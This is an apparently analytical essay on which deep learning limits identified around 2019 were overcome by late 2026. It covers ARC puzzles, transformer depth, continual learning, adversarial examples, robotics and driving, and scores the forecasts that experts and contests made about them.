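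Chollet wrote in 2019 that no existing machine learning technique, including deep learning, seemed able to approach ARC, his set of grid puzzles. He suggested searching for a short program that turns each puzzle's "before" grids into its "after" grids. By his account, larger language models improved only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. That December, a preview of OpenAI's o3, which reasoned at length before answering, scored 75.7%. OpenAI had trained it on some of the public puzzles.

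Chollet and colleagues then made harder puzzles for ARC-AGI-2. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, which instead uses interactive environments whose rules the player has to discover. People could solve all of the environments.

| Test | Early result | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Under 1% (leading models, March 2026) | 70.3% on the standard setup, 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models |

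The early results come from the papers that introduced the two tests, and ARC Prize verified Astra's scores.

These scores show that deep learning can solve at least some of these puzzles. They are weaker evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense, because developers knew the format and could train on similar puzzles. By his definition, a high score after extensive practice shows skill, not efficient learning. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also questions whether the test measures general intelligence or only aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle.

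The speed of progress suggests that some of the skill carries over. Models took five years to do well on the original puzzles, 18 months to go from 3% to 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, and eight months to go from under 1% to 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3. Developers also spent more each year, which could explain part of the acceleration. But leading models scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-3 when it was new, so what they had learned from the earlier puzzles was not enough for an unfamiliar format that people found manageable.

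### A fixed number of layers

A transformer has no way to apply more layers to a longer input, so the first word of its answer can depend on only a fixed number of successive operations. In June 2019 Michael Hahn proved that, because of this limit, transformers cannot handle certain simple patterns at every length unless the number of layers or attention units (the parts that look up other words) grows with the input.

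William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal have proved that a fixed-depth transformer with realistic numerical precision can solve only problems that a shallow circuit can solve. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, a shallow circuit can't track the positions of five cups through a list of swaps of any length, so such a transformer can't either.

A network could ease this limit in practice by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs. Each round would halve the list, so 1,000 swaps would take ten rounds and a million would take 20. A deep network has enough layers for that, if it learns the method in training. Other problems, such as predicting the result of running an arbitrary program, seem to have no such shortcut.

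Writing out intermediate steps lifts the limit. Each word a model writes becomes part of its input, so the next word can build on a result that has already passed through all the layers. If the model writes down the position of the cups after every swap, each step needs only the latest positions and the next swap. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that transformers that can write enough steps can solve every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length.

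These theorems show what a model could do with some setting of its weights, but they don't show that training will find that setting. For instance, the language models of 2021 did worse on the MATH benchmark when they wrote out their steps. Small error rates also compound over a long chain of steps.

Dong, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy*, tested models on 115 tasks ranked by the kind of memory a machine needs to solve them. In an easy one, the model must decide whether a string consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Accuracy fell as the memory requirements rose. Longer reasoning kept helping, but reaching practical reliability would have required a prohibitive amount of computation. Dong and colleagues conclude that the models are limited by inefficiency, not by an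 absolute ceiling. Ordinary programs do the same tasks with far less computation.

### New parts or more scaling?

Today's best systems write out their reasoning, run code and look things up. Whether this vindicates the critics depends on the definitions of architecture and scaling. It does if every tool counts as part of the architecture, but written reasoning is a form of scaling if scaling includes the computation a system uses while answering.

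The critics can point out that these additions closely resemble what they asked for. Marcus wanted to combine deep learning with symbolic systems, which apply explicit rules to variables, and his examples included lines of computer code. A Python interpreter and the proof checker Lean are both such systems. A model that writes several programs for an ARC puzzle, runs them on the examples and keeps one that works is following Chollet's 2019 outline fairly closely. Larger models gained only five points on ARC in four years, which also suggests that size alone was not enough. On ARC-AGI-3, changing the setup around Astra raised its score by almost 30 points.

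Defenders of scaling can reply that the network is still a transformer, and that nobody has added a special component for variables or rules. Python had existed for decades, but a network that couldn't write a correct program couldn't use it. Networks learned to do so by training on far more text and code, and by reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks. Chollet had also expected researchers to write a special programming language containing basic human knowledge about objects and space, which he called critical to general progress in AI. General-purpose models learned to solve the puzzles without it.

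Removing one part of a system at a time shows what each part contributes. Zhou and colleagues' model failed most of the long commands without written instructions for splitting them into steps, so the instructions were essential. Other models did clearly worse with the same instructions, so the network mattered too. Retrieval supplies facts newer than the training data, which no amount of earlier training can do. The critics were therefore right that a network answering in one go lacked important abilities, but wrong insofar as they expected the remedy to require a different kind of network.

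Causal models are harder to judge. Marcus asked whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin, and wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had tried such questions with deep learning. Language models now answer elementary questions like this well, but a correct answer does not show whether the model worked out the consequences or relied on similar sentences in its training text.

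### Learning after release

Training a network on something new can erase what it knew before, because old and new skills share weights. For example, suppose a network has two weights, both equal to 1. Its old skill requires them to add up to 2, and a new skill requires the first to be 3. Training on the new skill alone raises the first weight to 3 and leaves the second at 1, so the sum becomes 4 and the network loses the old skill. Weights of 3 and −1 would satisfy both requirements, but training on the new examples doesn't change the second weight because the new skill doesn't depend on it.

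Mixing old examples into the new training solves this small case and helps in large networks, but it requires keeping the old data and repeating part of the old training. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed penalizing changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. This reduces forgetting, but as tasks accumulate, the network becomes less able to learn new ones.

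In late 2026 developers still usually freeze a model's weights at release. After that, new information reaches the model through the prompt, retrieved documents and notes from earlier sessions. These inputs can do more than supply facts. In *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, a network that had practised learning from examples in its input could combine newly inferred rules on unseen tasks. In Artificial Analysis' test, the language models controlling a simulated humanoid also improved by keeping notes and code from their practice runs.

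Notes are a partial substitute for continuous learning. The model has to reread them each time, they use up limited prompt space, and some skills, such as playing the violin, are hard to put into words. Scaling has made notes much more useful because larger models can use longer prompts, but it has not produced a model that learns continuously from its work without forgetting. Of the four missing parts, continuous learning comes closest to what the critics described.

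### Fine visual detail

Visual perception also remains a weakness, and caused 73% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam. The architecture is a plausible cause. In many systems, a separate network called an encoder first turns the picture into a limited set of numbers, often without access to the user's question. If the encoder discards a small detail that the question depends on, later reasoning cannot recover it.

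Sometimes, though, the encoder keeps the necessary detail and the language model fails to use it. In 2024 Pooyan Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues found that leading models often failed simple visual tests, such as saying whether two circles overlap. When they trained small classifiers on the output of image encoders, they found that it contained enough information to answer. Training could fix this problem without adding a new component, whereas recovering detail that the encoder has lost would require a better encoder or a second look at the image.

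### Adversarial examples under other designs

No change in architecture has eliminated adversarial examples. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced capsule networks in 2017, partly because convolutional networks are poor at recognizing objects from new viewpoints. Felix Michels and colleagues found in 2019 that attackers could fool capsule networks as easily as convolutional ones. When transformers spread to image recognition, early comparisons suggested that they resisted attacks better than convolutional networks. Yutong Bai and colleagues showed in 2021 that this advantage disappeared when both were trained the same way.

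The Go experiments are even harder to reconcile with the missing-parts explanation. KataGo already had search, one of the parts the critics called for, and attackers still beat it. They also beat a program built on a transformer.

Some network designs guarantee that a small enough change to a picture won't alter the answer. Engineers restrict the network's weights so that no class's score changes by more than the size of the change to the picture. If "horse" leads the next class by a margin m, a change smaller than m/2 can't alter the answer, because it lowers the horse score by less than m/2 and raises any other score by less than m/2. However, the guarantee covers only small changes of the specified kind, and these networks classify fewer ordinary photographs correctly than unrestricted ones. The highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 still belongs to a conventional convolutional network whose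 resistance comes from adversarial training.

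## What forecasters predicted between 2016 and 2022

We already know that AI systems learned to do research mathematics but remained vulnerable to adversarial examples, so explanations written now can be biased by hindsight. Predictions written down beforehand are a check on this. Between 2016 and 2022, researchers, critics and professional forecasters made many predictions relevant to the twelve limits. They mostly expected too little of language models and too much of robots. In the one forecasting contest that covered adversarial examples, they also overestimated progress.

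### Laundry before mathematics

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 replied in May and June 2016. Between 24 and 52 of them estimated when AI would reach each of the survey's 32 milestones.

| Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothes-shop employee | 2022 |
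| Assemble any Lego set with general-purpose robot hardware | 2024 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 |
| Recognize a new kind of object after seeing one labelled picture | 2025 |
| Write a school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 |
| Outrun the fastest people over five kilometres with a two-legged robot | 2028 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, an American university mathematics contest | 2050 |
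| Routinely prove theorems worthy of top journals, and choose which theorems to prove | 2059 |

The researchers expected all three robot milestones more than 20 years before the Putnam. The actual order was nearly the reverse. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best student had scored 90. The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis came 33 years before the median forecast for research mathematics, although that milestone also requires machines to work alone and choose their own theorems.

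Robots are taking longer to learn to fold laundry than forecasters predicted. In 2024 a robot from Physical Intelligence could fold clothes from a dryer, but more slowly than a person. The predicted date for assembling Lego has also passed, and a robot that screws in a light bulb only 36% of the time is unlikely to be able to assemble any set it is given.

The survey collected respondents' predicted dates but not their reasons. They may have ranked the tasks by how hard people find them, the intuition Moravec had warned against in 1988.

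An early check of the results did not show this pattern. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, judged that AI had reached ten milestones by March 2023, while the surveyed researchers had expected nine. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given to an event and its outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't), was 0.21. Lower scores are better, and giving every milestone a 50% chance would have scored 0.25. Moving all the dates earlier or later by a factor of 1.5 would have worsened the score, so the researchers were not simply too optimistic or too pessimistic.

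But an accurate total can hide errors that cancel out. The blog Planned Obsolescence noted in 2023 that games and robotics had progressed more slowly than the researchers expected, while language and programming had progressed faster.

The distant dates are much less reliable than the order. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined answer was an even chance by 2061. Other respondents were asked almost the same question, when machines could take over every occupation, and put it at 2138. These views changed little after three years of progress. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey from late 2019 in which researchers gave human-level AI an even chance by 2060.

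### Brooks's dated predictions

Rodney Brooks expected much less of robots than the survey's respondents did. In *My Dated Predictions*, published on 1 January 2018, Brooks (2018) observed that people tend to underestimate how long a new technology takes to spread after its first demonstration. He therefore worded most of his predictions as "no earlier than" a given year. He has scored them every January since, and in summer 2026 he also settled several that were not yet due (Brooks, 2026, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*).

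| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's scoring in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Correct: Waymo served five cities in 2025 and planned ten for 2026 |
| A driverless taxi that picks up and drops off anywhere within a limited area | Not before 2032 | Open: Waymo seems to offer this, but people help the cars remotely |
| A robot that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door | In use not before 2028 | Correct: nobody has given a plausible demonstration |
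| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | Not before 2028 | Correct: no robot does even one of them dependably |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 to 2040 | Open: progress has been very slow |
| A conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context | In use by 2025 | Too optimistic |
| A widely recognized "next big thing" beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Correct: large language models, in 2023 |

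Brooks concludes that the predictions held up well and were, if anything, a little too optimistic. He also counts 20 predictions about self-driving cars that car and technology executives made around 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none had come true.

The scoring has two weaknesses. First, a "no earlier than" prediction is correct if the event doesn't happen before the given date, so a list made up largely of them mostly tests whether the forecaster was too pessimistic. Second, the score can depend on how a term is defined. The second row is the best candidate for a prediction that was too pessimistic, since Brooks wrote in January 2025 that Waymo's San Francisco service looked and felt like the one predicted for 2032. A passenger might well count that service, but Brooks does not, because in 2018 "driverless" meant that nobody would help from a distance.

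The last row is also generous. Brooks admits having had no idea that language models would be the next big thing, and a year before the verdict had guessed it would be a combination of neural networks and symbolic methods. Large language models are deep neural networks, as Brooks's own account of their history explains, so they do not seem to go beyond deep learning.

Of the twelve limits, Brooks was right that robot manipulation and driving would still be unsolved. His prediction about conversational agents relates to learning after deployment, and there he was too hopeful, because today's models still lack a memory that updates as they work. His list doesn't cover mathematics or adversarial examples.

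### Two essays on method

Two well-known arguments from 2019 differed on whether scaling would be enough. Neither included a timetable, but both had implications that could be checked against later results.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (13 March 2019) that over 70 years, general methods that exploit growing computation had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. In 1997, a chess program that relied on massive search defeated the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods had overtaken programs with built-in knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton reasoned that built-in knowledge always helps at first but eventually stops helping and gets in the way, while search and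 learning keep improving as computation becomes cheaper.

Sutton's essay fits the four limits that models overcame: commonsense questions, mathematics, learning from few examples and abstract puzzles. On each, general-purpose models did better than systems with specially designed knowledge. But language models match the essay imperfectly. Sutton wanted agents that discover things as people do instead of containing what people have already discovered, and these models began by learning from a vast record of human discoveries.

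Sutton's essay is little help on the other eight limits. It doesn't specify when or in what order problems should be solved, so a limit that persists in 2026 does not contradict it. Driving fits his argument least well so far, because Waymo's maps and restricted service areas are human engineering of the kind he expected to lose in the long run.

In September 2019 Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis made nearly the opposite case in their book Rebooting AI. Extending the argument Marcus had made in 2018, they wrote that deep learning needed too much data, failed too easily in unfamiliar situations, and would not become trustworthy without common sense and explicit models of the world. One of their examples was a children's story in which a boy finds a lost wallet and asks a man whether it is his. The man slaps his pocket. Any reader can infer why without being told, but Marcus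 and Davis argued that a program would need a model of the people and events to make such inferences.

This was wrong as a prediction of what general-purpose networks would be able to do, although language models' correct answers do not settle whether they use the kind of model Marcus and Davis had in mind. The book's warnings about reliability have held up better. Adversarial examples persist, image recognition still makes errors on unusual scenes, language models still make false statements confidently, and neither household robots nor self-driving cars can handle every situation they encounter.

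A reader in 2019 who trusted Sutton on language and mathematics, and Marcus and Davis on robots and reliability, would have predicted progress well. But neither side said to divide the topics this way.

### Steinhardt's contest

The most direct evidence comes from a contest in which the same people forecast both ordinary and adversarial accuracy. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. For each of four benchmarks, between 60 and 70 people gave probability distributions for the best published score at the end of June in each of the next four years.

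One of the four benchmarks was MATH, which Steinhardt's group had helped create. Another was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions ranging from school to professional level. The third tested whether models could recognize actions in short videos. The fourth was robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, the standard test of how well models classify small photographs that have been altered to fool them.

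| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 points |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Attacked CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

Robustness was the only benchmark where results fell short of the forecast. The two language results were outside the ranges that forecasters had thought 90% likely to contain them. According to Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters had considered any score above 20% on MATH extremely unlikely.

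Steinhardt had expected even lower scores, and found the forecast of 52% on MATH by 2025 surprisingly high and 80% by 2028 wild. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a separate group with a good forecasting record, to forecast the MATH score in 2026. The group gave a 75% chance that models in 2026 would still score below the level they had in fact reached by June 2022. So the low prizes at Hypermind, about $20 per person per question, don't explain the error.

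The surprise on MATH was so large partly because of luck. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text, and Google published the result on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted. The previous record was about 7%, so if the paper had come out a day later, the forecasters would have been too optimistic about MATH as well.

The robustness result also depends on the date at which it is checked. The network that held the record in June 2022 is listed on RobustBench with a date of March 2021, five months before the forecasts, so the record had not improved at all since the forecasts were made. A network published in 2023 reached 70.69%, passing the forecast about a year late.

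Steinhardt found it somewhat worrying that capabilities had advanced quickly while a safety property lagged. One benchmark over ten months is weak evidence for such a general contrast, especially when record scores improve in jumps. Results over a longer period are better evidence. This table compares the 2021 forecasts for MATH with what happened.

| End of June | Forecast made in 2021 | Best score on MATH |
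|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| 2024 | 31% | At least 76.6% (OpenAI's GPT-4o) |
| 2025 | 52% | Above 90% |

The score in June 2022 had almost reached the forecast for June 2025. Over the same four years, the CIFAR-10 record rose by only about seven points, all from adversarially trained networks. The gap between the two benchmarks was therefore real, even if the contest's first deadline exaggerated it.

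### Experts learn faster

The following summer, Steinhardt registered forecasts of June 2023 scores on MATH and MMLU. The results fell near the middle of the forecast distributions, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) rates Steinhardt's forecasts and those of Metaculus, a site that combines many people's predictions, as the best calibrated. Hypermind's forecasters underestimated progress by the widest margins. In July 2022, their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, but GPT-4 scored 86.4% the next spring.

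*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites an earlier analysis of 64 questions about AI that found only weak and inconclusive evidence of bias, so it would be wrong to conclude that AI forecasts are always too low.

Experts again did better than generalists in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which covered threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The 169 participants were either experts or superforecasters, generalists with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

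| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

In the first round of the tournament, superforecasters gave a 5% chance that the best MATH score would be above 55% in 2024. Minerva reached 50% at about the time they were answering, and many had evidently not heard of it. By the final round, the experts' median forecast for the best score in 2024 was 80%.

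Across all 38 questions with known answers, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. Both groups made the opposite error on climate technology, where they overestimated progress. Superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. As in the 2016 survey, people overestimated progress that depended on building physical equipment and underestimated progress in software, though two examples are too few to establish a general pattern.

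Some of the error on AI may have come from underestimating how much developers would spend. Planned Obsolescence reports that both groups expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost between about $100 million and $180 million. By January 2026, Brooks put the cost of training new versions of large language models in the billions. A forecaster who understood how scaling affects benchmark scores could still have guessed far too low, because developers scaled much more than expected.

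Forecasts improved once there was a steady trend to follow. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts with results on five benchmarks, and most were fairly close. Forecasters expected 88% on a test of fixing real software faults, and the best score was 80.9%. They underestimated progress on professional cybersecurity tasks (62% forecast, 82% actual) and simple computer use (60% forecast, 72.6% actual). All five benchmarks measure average success on a fixed set of tasks, so they cannot show whether forecasters have become better at predicting worst-case reliability.

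None of these contests included a question about why a score would rise or stall. A forecaster who expected accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images to lag might have been thinking of missing data, a determined attacker or a faulty architecture, or might only have extrapolated a trend. Steinhardt's forecast for 2023 came closest to giving a cause. It listed likely sources of improvement on MATH, including larger models and better step-by-step reasoning, and estimated how many points each would add. Most of these sources contributed, although the list left out the extra data that larger models usually train on. Steinhardt did not make a similar list for robustness.

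## Sorting the 2019 limits with each explanation

The forecasters of 2016 to 2022 mostly gave numbers without reasons, so their record doesn't show which explanation would have been the best guide. A more direct test is to turn each explanation into a rule that someone could have used in December 2019, apply it to the twelve limits, and compare the results with what happened.

Applying a rule to a limit gives a call of "falls" (the limit will have fallen by late 2026), a call of "stands" (it will not have fallen, even if it has narrowed), or no call. Four of the twelve limits fell. Anyone applying the rules today already knows the outcomes, so each call needs a reason that was available in 2019.

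### Four rules from before 2020

*What can machine learning do?* (Brynjolfsson and Mitchell, December 2017) contained versions of all four rules. It gave eight criteria for tasks that suit machine learning. For example, large sets of examples with answers had to exist or be possible to create, and users had to tolerate some errors. The task could not require dexterity, or long chains of reasoning that draw on common sense. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Suitability for Machine Learning Rubric*, researchers used an expanded list of 23 criteria to score every job task in O*NET, a database of occupations.

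Under the coverage rule, a limit disappears if many examples with correct answers exist or a program can generate them. Boykis (2017) quotes an essay in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argued that, for many real problems, collecting data is much easier than writing a program. Feldman argued in 2019 that a shortage of data on rare cases was the main obstacle to accuracy.

Under the adversary rule, scaling overcomes a limit if success is averaged over ordinary inputs, but not if every input must succeed or an attacker chooses the input. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes the simplest possible attack, which is to submit ordinary inputs until one fails. This works on any model with an error rate above zero. The paper also cites an artificial data set on which an attacker could reliably find errors even though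 the model failed on fewer than one in 100 million random inputs. At the time, nobody had shown the same for photographs.

Under the embodied-data rule, a limit stands if the task requires physical interaction. The rule doesn't cover other limits. *Deep Learning in Robotics* (2017) reports that one team needed 14 robots and two months to record 800,000 attempts at grasping objects, and that another used 700 hours of robot time to record 50,000 attempts. Sünderhauf, Brock and colleagues (2018) warned in *The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics* that robots posed problems of learning and embodiment that computer vision research did not typically address.

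Under the architecture rule, a limit remains if overcoming it requires one of the four parts that critics called missing: rules over variables, causal models, memory that keeps learning, and search. Marcus applied this rule in 2018. He argued that commonsense reasoning was essentially outside the scope of deep learning, and that networks could be fooled because they failed to generalize beyond the training examples.

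The architecture rule gets two scores because written reasoning and tools arguably supply two of the missing parts, rules over variables and search. In the "with tools" version, a limit falls if overcoming it required either part. To use this version in 2019, someone would have had to know that developers would add written reasoning and tools and that models would use them well.

### The calls

A tick marks a correct call, a cross marks a wrong one, and a dash means no call. All the reasons refer to what people knew in 2019.

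| Limit and outcome | Coverage | Adversary | Embodied data | Architecture | Architecture with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Commonsense questions (fell) | ✓ Falls: text exists in bulk | ✓ Falls: tests average over questions | – | ✗ Stands: needs causal models | ✗ Stands: still missing |
| 2. Mathematics (fell) | ✓ Falls: programs generate and check problems | ✓ Falls: exams average over questions | – | ✗ Stands: needs rules over variables | ✓ Falls: code supplies rules |
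| 3. Few examples (fell) | ✓ Falls: big data sets can be cut into many small tasks | ✓ Falls: tests average over questions | – | ✗ Stands: needs rules over variables | ✓ Falls: code supplies rules |
| 4. Natural changes in images (narrowed) | ✗ Falls: programs can add blur and noise to labelled photographs | ✗ Falls: nobody chooses the changes | – | – | – |
| 5. New combinations (narrowed) | ✗ Falls: a small grammar generates thousands | ✗ Falls: tests average over combinations | – | ✓ Stands: needs rules over variables | ✗ Falls: code supplies rules |
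| 6. Abstract puzzles (fell) | ✗ Stands: only 1,000, each with its own rule | ✓ Falls: tests average over puzzles | – | ✗ Stands: needs search | ✓ Falls: models can write and test programs |
| 7. Adversarial examples (persisted) | ✗ Falls: attacks generate labelled examples | ✓ Stands: an attacker chooses | – | ✓ Stands: needs rules over variables | ✗ Falls: code supplies rules |
| 8. Confident false statements (narrowed) | ✗ Falls: factual text and captions exist in bulk | ✗ Falls: tests average over statements | – | – | – |
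| 9. Stable answers (narrowed) | ✗ Falls: programs can reword questions | ✓ Stands: every version must be right | – | ✓ Stands: needs rules over variables | ✗ Falls: code supplies rules |
| 10. Learning after deployment (persisted) | ✗ Falls: existing data can be presented task by task | ✗ Falls: tests average over old and new tasks | – | ✓ Stands: needs memory that keeps learning | ✓ Stands: still missing |
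| 11. Robot manipulation (narrowed) | ✓ Stands: recordings are few and simulators poor | ✗ Falls: tests average over attempts | ✓ Stands: needs physical contact | ✓ Stands: needs causal models | ✓ Stands: still missing |
| 12. Driving (narrowed) | ✗ Falls: cars record driving in bulk | ✓ Stands: any mistake can kill | ✓ Stands: needs physical action | ✓ Stands: needs causal models | ✓ Stands: still missing |

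The architecture rule gives no prediction for natural changes in images, because Marcus allowed that adding altered pictures to the training data could help in computer vision. It also gives no prediction for false statements, because the critics named no specific component that would prevent them.

Two baselines make no use of any explanation: "everything falls" and "nothing falls".

| Rule | Hits | Misses | No call | Hits among the 4 that fell | Hits among the 8 that did not |
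|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 4 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Adversary | 7 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Embodied data | 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Architecture | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Architecture with tools | 6 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Everything falls | 4 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Nothing falls | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

None of the rules makes more correct predictions than the baseline "nothing falls". That baseline does well only because most of the limits still stand, and it doesn't distinguish one limit from another. The architecture rule has much the same defect, since every prediction it makes is "stands".

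The coverage rule's predictions are close to the opposite baseline. By 2019 researchers could find or generate examples of nearly everything on the list, so the rule predicts "stands" for only two limits, abstract puzzles (wrongly) and robot manipulation (correctly). The adversary rule is the only one of the four that classifies all the fallen limits correctly, but it overestimates progress on five others.

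Counting tools as missing parts doesn't raise the architecture rule's score. Its results for mathematics, learning from few examples and puzzles become correct, but its results for new combinations, adversarial examples and stable answers become wrong. Learning from few examples also shouldn't count in the rule's favor, because GPT-3 could already do this from its prompt without using tools or writing out its reasoning.

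### Mathematics and new combinations

The architecture rule fails most clearly on mathematics. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell also counted long chains of reasoning against a task, but they made an exception for Go and chess because a computer can simulate these games quickly and perfectly, and so collect millions of correctly labeled examples. They added that most real-world problems can't be simulated this way.

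A reader could have noticed in 2019 that mathematics resembles Go in this respect. A program can generate calculations with their answers, and a proof checker can test whether any proof written in its language is valid. But a Go program can start by playing random moves, which always produce a winner, whereas random steps almost never prove an interesting theorem. A model therefore needed some skill at mathematics first, which it got mostly from human text.

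The limit on new combinations counts as a correct prediction for the architecture rule, but that overstates the rule's success. The critics' main examples were short, such as "jump twice", and today's models handle most combinations of that kind. The failures that keep this limit in place occur mainly in long chains of steps, where small error rates add up. By 2019, researchers had also proposed remedies other than special architectures. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* cites work from that year on generating extra training examples, alongside earlier work on special architectures.

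### Adversarial examples

The coverage rule fails on adversarial examples, even though they are very easy to produce. An attack program can generate any number of them, and each keeps the correct label of the original image. There was even some evidence of success by the end of 2019, when the best robust accuracy on RobustBench was 15 points higher than in 2018.

Gilmer and colleagues explained in 2018 why a large number of examples might not be enough. If the attacker must choose a method before the defender trains a model, the attacks form a fixed distribution, and the defender can cover it as usual by training on samples from it. But if the defender must release the model first, the attacker can design inputs for that particular model, and samples collected beforehand won't represent those inputs. Gilmer and colleagues also noted that three papers had together shown that 18 published defences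 were weaker than reported.

The same work gives a reason not to put too much weight on this limit. It looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make invisible changes and found no compelling case. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. The adversary rule is therefore right about a test that many researchers use, but attackers outside the laboratory often have easier options.

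### Robot manipulation

The adversary rule is wrong about robot manipulation. Nobody attacks a household robot, and a robot that drops one cup in a hundred could still be useful, so the rule predicts that this limit falls. But robots still fail often at ordinary tasks, and the rule doesn't account for skills that are poor on average.

The embodied-data rule gets this limit right, with good evidence from the time. In *RoboNet*, Dasari, Ebert and colleagues (2019) pooled about 162,000 recordings from seven kinds of robot because most laboratories worked with one robot in one setting. They wrote that building simulators took so much manual work that nobody had matched the variety of the real world. When their robots had to move an object to a chosen spot using a new camera angle, a model trained on 90 views left the object 16 cm from the target on average, compared with 23 cm for a model trained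 on one view.

In those same results, a model trained on the pooled data needed only about 400 recordings from a new robot to do better than one trained on 4 to 20 times as much data from that robot alone. A forecaster who expected laboratories to keep pooling data could therefore have predicted that the limit would narrow.

In 2017, though, Brynjolfsson and Mitchell blamed robots' clumsiness mainly on their mechanical hands and arms, not on machine learning. That explanation leads to the same prediction, so the fact that the prediction came true doesn't establish that data was the cause. *Teach and Grow* (2026) still gives priority to data, and points out that demonstrations seldom include the most useful cases, such as unstable grips and the situations that follow a mistake.

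### Driving

None of the four rules fits driving well. The coverage rule predicts that the limit falls, because recordings are plentiful, but driverless taxis still need set service areas and remote staff. The other three rules correctly predict that it stands, but a forecaster using any of them would have expected less than Waymo has achieved.

The adversary rule is too strict if it treats every possible mistake as disqualifying. People accept human drivers who sometimes crash. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* argued in 2017 against holding self-driving cars to a standard of perfection, on the grounds that cars in widespread use would cover more miles, learn faster and become safer sooner. In practice, nobody could have enforced a much stricter standard by test-driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that demonstrating a car's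 safety could take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, which would have taken the test fleets of the time decades or centuries.

The embodied-data rule is right about driving, but its reason is doubtful because recordings of driving are not scarce. Waymo made up for some of what its networks lacked with maps, extra sensors and people who respond to the cars' requests for guidance, which the architecture rule leaves out. None of the rules accounts for engineering that makes the task itself easier.

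### Two questions instead of one

The coverage and adversary rules are wrong in opposite ways about several limits, so combining them might work better. Under the combined rule, models overcome a limit only if developers can easily produce the cases that models fail, with correct answers, and the intended use doesn't require success on every input.

| | Average success is enough | Every input must succeed |
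|---|---|---|
| Failing cases are cheap to produce | Commonsense questions, mathematics, few examples (fell); natural changes in images, new combinations (narrowed); learning after deployment (persisted) | Stable answers (narrowed); adversarial examples (persisted) |
| Failing cases are not cheap to produce | Abstract puzzles (fell); confident false statements, robot manipulation (narrowed) | Driving (narrowed) |

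Two answers change if we ask about the cases where models fail instead of examples in general. Factual text is plentiful, but most of models' factual errors are about rare facts, and a program can't generate someone's true birthday if nobody recorded it. Examples of ordinary driving are also plentiful, but there are few of driving during a citywide power cut.

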